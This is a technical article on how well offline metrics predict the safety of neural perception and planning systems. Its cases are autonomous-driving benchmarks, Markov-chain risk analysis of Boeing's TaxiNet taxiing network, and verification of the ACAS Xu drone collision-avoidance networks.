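That later work, *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025), weights each object by its criticality, which is based mainly on the time until a collision or near miss, multiplied by the severity of a possible crash. The worst error counts 16 times as much as an ordinary one and the second worst 4 times as much, so many easy detections cannot hide one dangerous miss. In one simulated scenario, the detector missed a car approaching from the left until the two vehicles collided. The object safety score fell from 0.74 to 0.04 over 28 frames, while the F1 score, a standard combination of precision and recall, stayed between 0.76 and 0.93.

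The example shows how an ordinary metric can miss an approaching crash. However, the researchers used artificial detectors with controlled errors and did not test whether the new score predicts how a car drives. The score also depends on many design choices, such as the weight of 16 and the assumed area within which a pedestrian is critical. The distance-weighted AP is much cruder, but it has had the more relevant test of being compared with how a car drives.

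### Planners scored against a human's path

An offline test of a planner typically uses a recording of a human driver. The planner receives the sensor data and proposes a path for the next few seconds, and the tester measures the average distance between that path and the one the human took. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026) still reports this average displacement error, alongside closed-loop results.

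Two results made researchers doubt open-loop testing, which scores driving software on recordings. Wang and colleagues recount that in the 2023 challenge for nuPlan, a planning benchmark based on real driving, the planner that ranked first in the open-loop test performed poorly when it had to drive in closed loop. In 2024, other researchers showed that a simple network could match the best planners' open-loop results on nuScenes using only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no information about the road or other vehicles.

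The second result partly reflects the choice of recordings. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *iPad*, note that about 75% of nuScenes scenarios involve trivial straight driving. A car going straight at a steady speed will probably still be doing so two seconds later. Their results include AD-MLP, a planner that also bypasses perception. It failed on all 220 routes of Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark with a safety-critical situation on every route. It also had by far the worst displacement error on the benchmark's recordings, at 3.64 metres, so more varied recordings were enough to reveal the weakness of a planner without perception.

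Displacement error is much less useful for comparing planners that detect their surroundings. In the same results, a planner called UniAD-Base had an error of 0.73 metres and a driving score of 45.81. The researchers' own planner, iPad, had a larger error of 0.97 metres but a higher driving score of 65.02.

The benchmark NAVSIM tries to improve on displacement error while still using recordings. It simulates the planned path for four seconds, with the other road users following their recorded movements, and calculates a composite score:

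Score = NC × DAC × (5 TTC + 2 C + 5 EP) / 12

NC measures whether the plan avoids at-fault collisions, DAC whether it stays on the drivable area, TTC whether it keeps enough time before a possible collision, C comfort, and EP progress along the route. A plan that is perfect except for a progress value of 0.8 scores 0.92. A plan that causes a collision with another road user scores zero, however good the rest is. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) still classes the original version as an open-loop test because the planner plans only once and gets no feedback.

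*NAVSIM* (2024) reported that its composite score agreed with closed-loop results better than nuPlan's open-loop score did. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with 83 planners and an updated composite score. Displacement error and nuPlan's open-loop score had almost no correlation with closed-loop performance, while the updated composite score had a correlation of 0.83. The planners received the true positions of objects, so the experiment tested planning without perception errors.

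Cao and colleagues then added a second stage, in which they generated artificial camera views from positions near the human's path and tested the planner again from those positions. They gave the most weight to positions close to where the planner's first plan would have taken the car. This raised the correlation to 0.89. They also used the artificial views to test a camera-based planner trained only on real images.

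| Images | Perception score | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| Real, on the human's path | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| Artificial, on the human's path | 37.6 | 61.0 |
| Artificial, away from the human's path | 36.9 | 44.2 |

The perception score measures how well the software mapped the road, walkways and vehicles around the car. Switching to artificial images lowered this score by 8.4 points but barely affected planning. Then moving the car off the human driver's path lowered the planning score by almost 17 points but barely affected perception. In this planner at least, a threshold on the perception score would have given a false alarm in the first case and missed the problem in the second.

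Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, tested 82 variants of a system that drives from camera and lidar data, on the same CARLA routes that Schreier and colleagues had used. The measure that classifies steering as left, right or straight had a correlation of 0.65 in the 2018 experiment, but its correlation with driving score here was 0.22. The correlation for another 2018 measure, which counts errors that are large relative to the correct steering angle, fell from 0.64 to 0.56. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier figures used the share of trips completed, but Aich and colleagues also found poor correlations with trip completion. So an offline metric that works in one experiment may not work in a harder one.

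The researchers' own metric gives more weight to errors where the model is uncertain. They run the network several times on the same input with random parts of it switched off, and use the variation in its answers as the weight. This raised the correlation to 0.69, and using several separately trained networks to measure uncertainty raised it to 0.80. The method includes weights that the researchers optimised, so its advantage might shrink on new models. In tests on small physical vehicles, it did well in short, controlled runs, but on longer outdoor routes an ordinary average error correlated more strongly with driving score.

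### Eight planners on two benchmarks

Wang and colleagues compared published results from NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. For seven planners, they reported a rank correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and driving score, which was not statistically significant. A negative correlation is expected because smaller errors should go with higher scores. But recalculating it from the seven published pairs gives only about −0.14, so the relationship appears even weaker than they reported.

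Across eight planners, the NAVSIM composite score had a correlation of 0.90 with driving score. Among its parts, progress had a correlation of 0.83, staying on the drivable area 0.71, and time to collision 0.59. Avoiding at-fault collisions had the lowest, at 0.45.

The comparison does not show that the collision sub-score predicts crashes poorly. It used driving score, which heavily weights finishing the route, rather than collision counts. The eight planners' collision sub-scores were also close together, between 97.8 and 99.5, which left little variation for measuring a correlation. That range still matters for safety, because it corresponds to at-fault collisions in roughly 2.2% of cases at one end and 0.5% at the other.

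SafeDrive, the planner with the best collision sub-score, ranked third of the eight on the composite score but fifth on driving score, where VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt overtook it.

| | SafeDrive | VADv2 | Hydra-NeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 99.5 | 98.3 | 98.1 |
| Stays on drivable area | 99.0 | 97.4 | 97.7 |
| Time to collision | 97.2 | 95.7 | 94.6 |
| Progress | 84.3 | 82.3 | 81.8 |
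| Composite score | 91.6 | 89.3 | 88.6 |
| Driving score | 66.8 | 76.2 | 73.9 |

Wang and colleagues think that SafeDrive was too cautious and lost points in closed loop for driving slowly and running out of time. The figures do not support this very well, because SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than either of the planners that overtook it in the closed-loop ranking. Wang and colleagues also say that the version of the driving score they used leaves out penalties for slow driving and relaxes the time limit.

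SafeDrive beat both rivals on every sub-score in the table, so no sensible reweighting could have predicted the reversal. Either something that NAVSIM does not measure made the difference, or the two tests did not compare quite the same thing. Other vehicles react to the car on Bench2Drive but not on NAVSIM. Developers may also train the same design separately for each benchmark, as Guo and colleagues did with iPad. Chance could have contributed too, because the same model's driving score can vary by about 5 points between runs, though SafeDrive trailed its rivals by 7 and 9 points.

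With only eight planners, one unusual planner has a large effect on the correlations. Removing SafeDrive raises the correlation for the collision sub-score from 0.45 to about 0.67. The approximate 95% confidence intervals are 0.5 to 0.98 for the composite score and −0.4 to 0.9 for the collision sub-score, so we cannot tell from these data which sub-scores matter most.

Results within a single design are mixed. Guo and colleagues tested 20 saved versions of iPad and found that the overall offline score and progress correlated positively with closed-loop driving, but the two collision-related sub-scores correlated negatively. They suggest this is because the other vehicles in the recordings could not react. By contrast, Wang and colleagues cite work by Waymo, the robotaxi company, in which offline error and closed-loop failures both fell in a regular way as one family of models grew. The relationship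 did not hold across families.

### How small errors grow and rare errors disappear

In an open-loop test, the car starts every frame on the human's path, whatever the planner just did. In closed loop, a small error puts the car in a slightly different position. The next input is then a little less like the training data, which makes another error more likely, a process called compounding error.

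Suppose a planner consistently aims one degree too far to the left at 35 km/h. If nothing corrects it, the car drifts sideways by about 17 cm per second. According to *LSM*, a paper on lane detection (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2024), German urban lanes leave a vehicle of the maximum legal width 70 cm of room, or 35 cm on each side if it is centred. Such a vehicle would reach the lane line in just over two seconds. After four seconds it would be 68 cm off centre and well over the line, but an open-loop test would record only the same one-degree error in every frame. If the planner instead erred by one degree to the left or right at random, the errors would largely cancel, although their average size would be identical.

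Codevilla and colleagues made the same point about steady and random errors, but adding up steering errors over several steps did not improve the correlation with driving performance. Drift therefore seems to be only part of the explanation. A planner's timing errors can also compound. Wang and colleagues describe a car that drives slightly too slowly, misses a green light, waits through the red and eventually runs out of time. They offer this as a possible cause of the differences they found, but have not shown that it was responsible.

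A system can also have a good offline average but perform poorly in rare situations, as the detector did in fog. Codevilla and colleagues scored three existing models on real dashboard videos by how often each model correctly predicted the driver's action.

| Model | All driving | Going straight | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward network | 78.0% | 90.0% | 32.4% |
| First network with memory | 81.8% | 90.2% | 49.3% |
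| Second network with memory | 83.3% | 90.4% | 50.7% |

The models were almost equally good at going straight, and even the best was wrong in about half the turns. Two of the models would have passed a threshold of 80% on the overall figure. Dangerous events are much rarer than turns, so they affect an average even less. If they make up 0.1% of the frames and a model's error in those frames becomes ten times as large, the average error rises by less than 1%.

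Displacement error can also penalise good driving. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that there is often more than one valid way to handle a situation, but the recording contains only the one the human chose. Aich and colleagues give the example of merging left or right on a freeway, where the two paths can be equally far from the recorded one but only one of them may lead into another car.

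### A good ranking can contain only unsafe cars

Even a perfect correlation would not show that any particular model was safe. If every detector in Schreier and colleagues' experiment had caused ten times as many collisions, the correlation with AP would have been the same. Correlation describes whether models with better scores tend to drive better than others, but an assessor who has to decide whether to approve one model needs to know how often that model will cause harm.

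In the NAVSIM comparison, three of the eight planners would have passed a threshold of 90 on the composite score, but on Bench2Drive those three completed 42%, 60% and 70% of the routes without an infraction. The routes are deliberately difficult, so the figures don't show how often they would fail in ordinary driving, but they give little reason to approve the planners.

To set a safety threshold on an offline score, a developer would need to know how the score relates to the actual rate of harm for that planner and its operating conditions. The relationship would have to hold near the threshold, where serious failures should be extremely rare, and estimating such low crash rates in simulation requires special methods. The relationship might also weaken once developers began to optimise for the score, a risk that Wang and colleagues raise. The closed-loop results in these correlation studies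 come from simulators, except for those that Aich and colleagues obtained with small vehicles. Cao and colleagues say they have not shown a correlation with the performance of real vehicles.

### Four minutes or three days

Developers still use offline scores largely because they are quick to compute. Schreier and colleagues could calculate their offline metrics for a detector in about four minutes, while driving all 36 routes took three days on one graphics processor. For 16 detectors, that is about an hour of computing compared with 48 days. Scores this quick to compute are useful for discarding weak candidates even if they are imperfect, and Schreier and colleagues recommend offline metrics for such rough comparisons.

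Random variation further increases the work of closed-loop testing. If the 5-point variation in driving score is a standard deviation, a developer would need about 16 runs of each planner to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. Published scores typically come from a single run.

Cao and colleagues' two-stage test is a compromise that needs 13 planner runs per scenario, compared with 80 for an eight-second closed-loop simulation. Preparing the artificial views takes one to two hours per scene, but a developer can reuse them for every planner. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* recommends using at least one test based on real recordings and one closed-loop test in which other road users react.

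Newer simulators rebuild camera views from real recordings as the car moves. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* uses one of these, AlpaSim, to run each model once through 913 scenes. It stops scoring a run when the car collides, leaves the road or strays at least four metres from the recorded path, so the results cover only driving that stays fairly close to that path.

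## An aircraft taxiing network: from image errors to the chance of leaving the taxiway

For a simple enough system, engineers can calculate the risk of a single version of the software from component measurements, which they could not do from the correlations in the driving experiments. Researchers have calculated this risk for TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along the centre line of an airport taxiway.

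A camera on the aircraft photographs the taxiway, and from each image TaxiNet estimates the plane's distance from the centre line and its angle to the line (the heading error). A controller turns these two estimates into a steering command, the plane moves, and the camera takes the next picture from the new position. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, analysed this loop against two safety properties from Boeing. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the centre line, because any farther would take it off the taxiway. Its heading error must also never exceed 35°, because the plane would then be hard to manoeuvre.

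On Boeing's test images, TaxiNet's estimates are off by about 1.2 metres and 7.9° on average. Both averages are well inside the limits, but they don't give the chance that the plane will exceed a limit.

### From a table of errors to a Markov chain

The researchers first reduced the plane's situation to a small number of states by dividing its position into five bands, each 3.2 metres wide, and its heading into three bands of about 23°: straight, left and right. They then ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images for which they knew the true position and heading, and counted how often it gave each estimate for each true state. A table of these counts is called a confusion matrix. This is the one for heading.

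| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 67.5% |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 95.7% |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 51.6% |

TaxiNet put 7,775 of the 11,108 images in the correct heading band, an accuracy of 70%. It was correct almost every time the plane was heading left, but only about half the time when the plane was heading right.

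Dividing each count by the total for its row gives a probability. If C(s, y) is the number of images with true state s and estimate y, the estimated chance of getting y in state s is:

α(s, y) = C(s, y) / (total of row s)

For a plane heading right, this gives a 51.6% chance that TaxiNet estimates the heading correctly, a 37.7% chance that it puts the plane in the straight band, and a 10.7% chance that it puts the plane in the left band. The last error is the worst, because a controller that steers against the estimated heading would turn the plane even further right.

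The researchers replaced the camera and the network with these probabilities. At each step, their model draws an estimate at random from the row for the plane's true state, the controller chooses a steering command from that estimate, and a simple set of rules for the plane's motion gives the next state. The chance of moving from state s to state s′ is therefore the sum of α(s, y) over every estimate y whose steering command would take the plane from s to s′.

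This is a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state. A program called a probabilistic model checker can calculate the chance that the chain reaches an error state within a given number of steps. It calculates this directly from the probabilities instead of running random simulations, so it can find very small risks without waiting for a rare event. PRISM, the model checker used here, took less than a tenth of a second for a 30-step calculation. The model's size depends on the number of states, not on the size of the network, so the same method would work for a far larger network.

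### Equal accuracy, unequal risk

An invented example shows why the calculation needs the separate rows and not only the overall accuracy. Suppose a plane can be at the centre of the taxiway, near the edge, or off the taxiway. When the network reads a central position correctly, the plane stays at the centre with probability 0.8, and a crosswind pushes it to the edge with probability 0.2. When the network misreads a central position, the controller steers the plane to the edge. At the edge, a correct reading brings the plane back to the centre, but a misreading sends it off the taxiway, where it stays.

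Now take two networks, each tested on equal numbers of central and edge images.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Misreadings at the centre | 2% | 18% |
| Misreadings at the edge | 18% | 2% |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Chance per step of moving from centre to edge | 21.6% | 34.4% |
| Chance per step of moving from edge to off the taxiway | 18% | 2% |
| Off the taxiway within 2 steps | 3.9% | 0.7% |
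| Off the taxiway within 10 steps | 26.4% | 4.7% |

For network A, the chance of moving from the centre to the edge is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.2 = 0.216. A plane that starts at the centre needs at least two steps to leave the taxiway, and the chance that it leaves in exactly two is 0.216 × 0.18, or 3.9%. The two networks have the same accuracy, but after ten steps network A is more than five times as likely as network B to have steered the plane off the taxiway. With network B, the plane reaches the edge more often but nearly always recovers.

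The mix of test images could make the comparison even more misleading. If 90% of the images came from the centre, network A would score 96.4% and network B only 83.6%, so a 90% threshold would accept the dangerous network and reject the safer one. Test and training sets can easily consist mostly of centre images, because a plane that is taxiing properly spends most of its time near the centre line. Păsăreanu and colleagues found that TaxiNet performed best on the centre line, which they attribute to training mainly on planes following the line.

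### Results with and without a run-time check

The researchers also tested whether discarding doubtful images would make the system safer. They derived rules that use the activity of TaxiNet's internal units to indicate when an estimate is likely to be off by more than 1 metre or 5°. An image that matches a rule fails the check, and the system takes another picture. After a set number of failures in a row, the system hands control to a fail-safe such as the pilot. Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 (82.1%) passed the check. The researchers rebuilt the confusion matrices from those images alone and ran the model again.

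*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* shows the error probabilities in graphs, without printing the values. Working through the model code in the extended version gives approximate figures for the first three moves of a plane that starts on the centre line, heading straight.

| Within three moves | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the taxiway | 0.91% | 0.40% |
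| Exceeds the heading limit | 1.7% | 0.76% |

The check more than halves both risks, but they remain high for an aircraft, and they accumulate. The researchers consider a short horizon sufficient because the system only steers from one waypoint to the next. But if a plane went through ten such stretches, starting each one centred and straight, its chance of leaving the taxiway would be about 8.7% without the check and 3.9% with it.

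With the check in place, the system sometimes aborts. The researchers report that the chance of this is very small, but their model assumes that each new picture has an independent 17.9% chance of failing the check. On that assumption, the probability of three failures in a row is 0.179³, or about 0.6%. But failures probably cluster from one picture to the next, as a detector's misses do between video frames. In the extreme case where the first failure always repeats, the probability of three in a row is 17.9%. The model also uses the same failure rate in every state, although the check might fail more often near the edge of the taxiway, where TaxiNet had less training.

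The probabilities in the model are estimates from a limited number of images. TaxiNet correctly classified 51.6% of the 1,972 images of a plane heading right, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 49.4% to 53.8%. To see how this uncertainty affects the whole system, the researchers used a tool called FACT, which calculates a confidence interval for the final risk from the image counts. At confidence levels from 95% to 99%, the plotted intervals extend no higher than roughly 4% for leaving the taxiway and 6% for exceeding the heading limit, and they are narrower with the check than without it.

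FACT is much slower than PRISM, and with a two-hour time limit the researchers could not go beyond the short horizon used in the table above. They also treated any error that did not occur in the data as impossible. For example, TaxiNet never classed a plane heading left as heading right, but zero errors in 2,101 images are consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.14%. This uncertainty hardly matters when the calculated risk is around 1%, but it would be the main obstacle to showing a risk of one in a million. To support an error rate that low for a single state, a developer would need about three million independent images without an error.

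Păsăreanu and colleagues call their result an average-case analysis and say that Boeing was more interested in the trends than in the exact probabilities. Boeing was retraining the network in response to the confusion matrices.

### Bright light and darkness

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided Boeing's images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet estimated the heading band correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. These figures average to the overall accuracy of 70% if about 43% of the images are bright, but that average describes neither condition well.

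The errors in the dark are also lopsided. When the plane was on the centre line and heading straight, TaxiNet classed 499 dark images correctly and 621 as heading left. In bright light, it classed 964 correctly and 44 as heading left. A controller using these estimates would therefore tend to steer a well-placed plane to one side in the dark.

Watson and colleagues built a separate Markov chain for each condition. They then defined a scenario as a fixed number of steps in one condition, 20 in this case, and joined scenarios together. For each scenario they calculated a summary with two parts. One part, b, gives the chance of reaching an error from each starting state, and the other, A, gives the chance of ending in each safe state. If the plane's starting state has the probabilities x, the chance of an error in two successive scenarios is:

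x·b₁ + x·A₁·b₂

The first term is the chance of an error in the first scenario. The second is the chance of getting through the first scenario and then having an error in the second, given where the first one left the plane. In a simple case with two safe states, a scenario that starts in state 1 ends in an error 20% of the time, in state 1 again 60% of the time and in state 2 the remaining 20%. If it starts in state 2, it ends in an error 10% of the time. If the plane starts in state 1 and goes through this scenario twice, the chance of an error is 0.2 + (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1), or 34%.

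The table gives the calculated chance of an error over two scenarios totalling 40 steps. For each sequence, the researchers considered every starting distribution that met a condition and reported the worst result. Each column's condition is at least a 90% chance of a particular start: on the centre line and heading straight in the first, near the centre with any heading in the second, and on the far right in the third.

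| Sequence | Centred and straight | Near the centre | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% | 9.9% | 21.5% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% | 37.1% | 45.2% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% | 57.0% | 45.5% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% | 69.4% | 61.3% |
| Pooled images | 30.7% | 46.2% | 39.9% |

For a plane that starts centred and straight, the pooled data overstate the risk in bright light about tenfold and understate the risk in the dark by almost half. The pooled model is unrealistic because it draws the lighting again at every step, when real lighting barely changes between one photograph and the next. The pooled figure would therefore mislead an airport that used the system only by day or only at night.

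The researchers warn that these probabilities come from highly simplified models and should be treated with caution. The large difference between bright and dark conditions is more believable than any single figure, because the underlying accuracy differs so much between the two.

They applied the same method to a simulated model race car that steers by lidar. If the car has at least a 90% chance of starting each track well placed, the worst-case chance of an error is 6.9% for four right turns and 33.8% for four left turns. It rises to 51.4% for a right turn, two straights and a left turn, even though this track has only one left turn. The first three segments can account for at most 6 percentage points of this, because following them with another right turn gives a total of only 6.0%. So most of the risk arises in the left turn, and it depends heavily on where the earlier segments leave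 the car. Adding up separate risk figures for each type of segment would leave out this dependence.

A designer may not know in advance how many scenarios the system will meet or in what order. Watson and colleagues therefore prove a general bound. They look for a condition on the plane's state that meets two requirements. From any state distribution that satisfies the condition, each scenario must have an error probability of at most ε. If the plane gets through the scenario, its new distribution must satisfy the condition too. The chance of an error in k scenarios, in any order, is then at most:

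1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

For bright scenarios alone, they found a suitable condition with ε = 0.01, which limits the risk to 9.6% over ten scenarios. For any mixture of bright and dark scenarios, they used ε = 0.306, and the bound reaches 52% after two scenarios and 84% after five. We can conclude little from a bound that high except that the system should not operate in the dark. The bound covers only starting positions that meet the condition, so it does not contradict the higher figures in the table, which include worse starting positions.

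### What the calculation assumes

All these figures depend on how well the Markov chain represents the real aircraft. Its most questionable assumption is probably that each estimate depends only on the plane's true state at that step, and not on earlier errors. In the invented example, a misreading at the centre followed by one at the edge has a probability of 0.02 × 0.18, or 0.36%, with either network. If the same glare caused both errors, the probability could be as high as 2% with the same confusion matrix, because every misreading at the centre might then be followed by one at the edge.

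Separating bright from dark images removes one source of this dependence, since the light now stays the same throughout a scenario. But the model still treats errors within a scenario as independent, although worn paint or a dirty lens could also make them persist. Measuring this would require image sequences from actual taxiing.

The method also assumes that the test images are representative of what the camera will see in use. In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) studied a similar taxiing system in a flight simulator, where the plane had to stay within 2 metres of the centre line. One version of its network had trained only on clear weather. When they tested it under an overcast sky at 12:15 p.m., its estimates showed a violation in only 1% of the cases where the plane was more than 2 metres off. Any risk calculated from the clear-weather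 errors would have been badly wrong. Asaadi and colleagues also point out that a plane can break the limit even when the network's estimates are accurate.

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, propose a way to check whether an old calculation still applies in a new place. They give each probability in the model a range instead of a single value, and use the model checker to find the highest risk those ranges allow. They then collect some data in the new environment and calculate how likely the true probabilities there are to fall within the original ranges. This gives a result such as 95% confidence that the system is at least 99% safe. If the new environment differs from the old one, the confidence falls.

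Their method gives a separate confidence figure for each state, but the way they combine these figures is questionable. Taking the lowest is cautious, but a state with little data can then lower the result for the whole system, so they recommend the median. With the 15 taxiway states, the median could remain high even if the model no longer fitted seven of them at all. If those seven included the states near the edge, the plane could be in serious danger while the reported confidence was still high.

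A third assumption is that the coarse states are adequate. The model treats a plane 1.7 metres from the centre line and one at 4.7 metres as in the same place, although the second is much closer to leaving the taxiway and its camera has a different view. The model also uses simple rules for motion and ignores the plane's speed. Peper and colleagues deal with the motion by calculating every state the plane could reach from anywhere in its current band and having the model checker use the worst one.

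Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, account for the change in accuracy within a band. They studied a car that brakes automatically for an obstacle. In one experiment, they used an artificial detector whose chance of detecting the obstacle falls from 62% at 30 metres to 38% at 40 metres. A model with a single band for that stretch would use an average of about 50%, and more data would only narrow the confidence interval around that average. Cleaveland and colleagues calculate a confidence interval for each band, then fit a smooth curve to all the data and widen each interval by the amount the curve changes within the band.

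The calculated range for the car's safety then contained the true value at every band width they tried. Without the widening, it did so only when the bands were very narrow. But narrow bands each contain fewer images, which makes the confidence intervals wider, so a developer has to compromise on band width or collect more data. The guarantee also requires the fitted curve to change at least as much as the detector's real performance. This was largely true in their experiments, but they have not proved it in general.

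None of these three methods removes the assumption that errors are independent. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), by Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, avoids it by establishing safety without error probabilities. The researchers leave the network out and work backwards from the safety property, through the controller and the plane's motion, to find every sequence of estimates that would keep the plane safe. The plane is then safe as long as the network's actual estimates match one of those sequences, regardless of how often errors occur or whether they cluster.

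Proving that TaxiNet will always produce safe sequences of estimates is infeasible, because nobody can model every image the camera might produce. The researchers suggest using the safe sequences as requirements for training and testing, or as a run-time monitor. Ideally, the monitor would compare each estimate with the plane's true position, but the system does not have that information, which is why it uses TaxiNet. The researchers therefore also derive a version that uses only the estimates. This version can still guarantee safety if the model of the controller and the plane is correct, but it has to reject some harmless sequences.

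## A collision-avoidance network for drones: proved in parts, unsafe in flight

A collision-avoidance network is easier to analyse than TaxiNet because its input is a handful of numbers, such as the distance to another aircraft and that aircraft's speed, rather than an image. Researchers have proved statements about such networks that hold for every combination of inputs within a stated range, but they have also shown that a drone following the same networks can fly into another aircraft.

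The networks come from research on the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), a family of systems intended to succeed TCAS II, which tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. ACAS Xa is for airliners, while ACAS Xu is for unmanned aircraft and can also order turns.

### A table of scores, compressed into 45 networks

ACAS X chooses its advice from a table that engineers compute in advance. They model an encounter as a Markov decision process, a Markov chain in which each action changes the chances of the next states. They assign a high cost to a collision and a small cost to an unnecessary alert. A method called dynamic programming then calculates the expected cost Q of giving advisory a in state s:

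Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

Here c is the immediate cost, the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the minimum is over the next advisory a′. In flight, the system looks up the current state and issues the advisory with the lowest expected cost.

Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, worked with an early table for horizontal manoeuvres. It has five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no turn), and weak or strong turns to the left or right, at 1.5° or 3° per second. Each state consists of the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its bearing and relative heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The table has 120 million states and 600 million scores, one for each advisory in each state. Even after engineers had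 thinned out the original by a factor of 180, the table took up more than 2 GB, too much for certified aircraft computers.

Julian and colleagues trained a 2.4 MB neural network to reproduce the scores. Its advisory differed from the table's in about 2% of states. It was also 50 times slower than looking up the table, so they replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost.

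### What Reluplex proved

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked ten properties of the 45 networks. Each network has 300 ReLUs, a common type of internal unit that passes on a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. If we know which units are passing on their input, the network reduces to linear equations, and a standard algorithm can determine whether any input breaks a property. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible on–off patterns. The Reluplex algorithm starts without fixing the pattern and considers a unit's two cases separately only when it cannot resolve that unit otherwise. If the search ends without finding an input that breaks the property, no such input exists.

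The third property concerns an intruder straight ahead and flying towards the drone. With distance ρ in feet, bearing θ and relative heading ψ in radians, and speeds v in feet per second, it is:

If 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v(drone) ≥ 980 and v(intruder) ≥ 960, then the score for "clear of conflict" is higher than the lowest score of any advisory.

The network selects the advisory with the lowest score, and in these conditions that advisory is never "clear of conflict". Katz and colleagues proved this for all 42 networks they tested it on.

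The property is reassuring but weak, because a network could satisfy it in every case and still command the turn far too late to prevent a collision. At those speeds the aircraft close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. A strong turn would move the drone only about 22 feet sideways in that time.

Katz and colleagues ran 171 checks across all ten properties. They proved the property in 130, found a violation in 36 and ran out of time in 5. Thirty-five of the violations concerned one property, that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. The researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks tend strongly to repeat their previous advisory. The remaining violation was a real discrepancy between the network and the table, which they planned to correct by retraining. They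 caution that Reluplex used rounded arithmetic, so its proofs are not guaranteed to be correct.

### Searching backward from a collision

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analyses the closed loop, in which the networks issue an advisory every second, the drone turns, and its new position determines the next input. Bak and Tran set out to prove that an intruder starting beyond the networks' range of 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) would never come within 500 feet of the drone at the same altitude, which they count as a near mid-air collision.

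The intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the drone follows each advisory exactly and immediately. A failure in these deliberately favourable conditions cannot be due to sensor noise or a slow response.

Most encounters end harmlessly, so Bak and Tran started from the near-collisions and worked backward. They divided all the near-collision states into 1,267,200 small sets. For each set, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier if the drone had just followed a particular advisory. They ran the networks on those earlier states and kept only the ones in which the networks would have issued that advisory. They repeated this second by second until no states remained or they reached a state outside the networks' range. Reaching such a state meant that a normal starting position led to a near-collision.

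A set contains infinitely many states, so nobody can run a network on all of them. Bak and Tran therefore rounded each state before giving it to the network, at first to steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5°. This made the number of inputs finite but slightly changed the system they were searching. Whenever they found a path to a near-collision, they replayed it without rounding. If the near-collision did not happen again, they made the steps smaller and repeated the search.

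They usually found a failure of the original networks in less than a minute. They describe four in detail.

| Drone's speed | Intruder's speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 83 knots | 660 knots | The drone turned as soon as the intruder came into range, but the intruder still came within 309 feet |
| 68 knots | 652 knots | The drone was clear of the intruder's path, but the networks turned it back into the path |
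| 571 knots | 710 knots | The aircraft started at different altitudes, and the drone kept turning right until they were 499 feet apart |
| 66 knots | 231 knots | A few seconds before the near-collision, the advice switched from weak left to strong right |

The second encounter is the most troubling because the safety system created the danger. Based on the starting positions and speeds, the intruder would have passed about 4,300 feet from the drone if the drone had flown straight.

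In the fourth encounter, the advice switched when the intruder passed directly behind the drone. At that point the intruder's bearing jumped from −180° to +180°, although its position had barely changed. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the near-collision.

These results apply to neural networks that imitate an early prototype of the table. Bak and Tran did not test the table itself or the ACAS Xu system in the published standard. They used the speed range the networks were trained on, which goes up to 1,200 feet per second (711 knots). The later standard covers speeds only up to 600 knots, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), and the intruder in each of the first three encounters flies faster than that. The fourth encounter is well within the limit and is the hardest to dismiss as unrealistic.

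These results are consistent with Katz and colleagues' proofs, because the four encounters at no point meet the conditions of any of the ten properties. In the second encounter, for example, the drone flies at 114 feet per second, while the third property applies only from 980. More properties could cover some of these situations, but each would still concern a single decision. The second encounter involves more than 50 consecutive turn advisories. To judge any one of them wrong, an engineer would need to know where the later advisories would take the drone.

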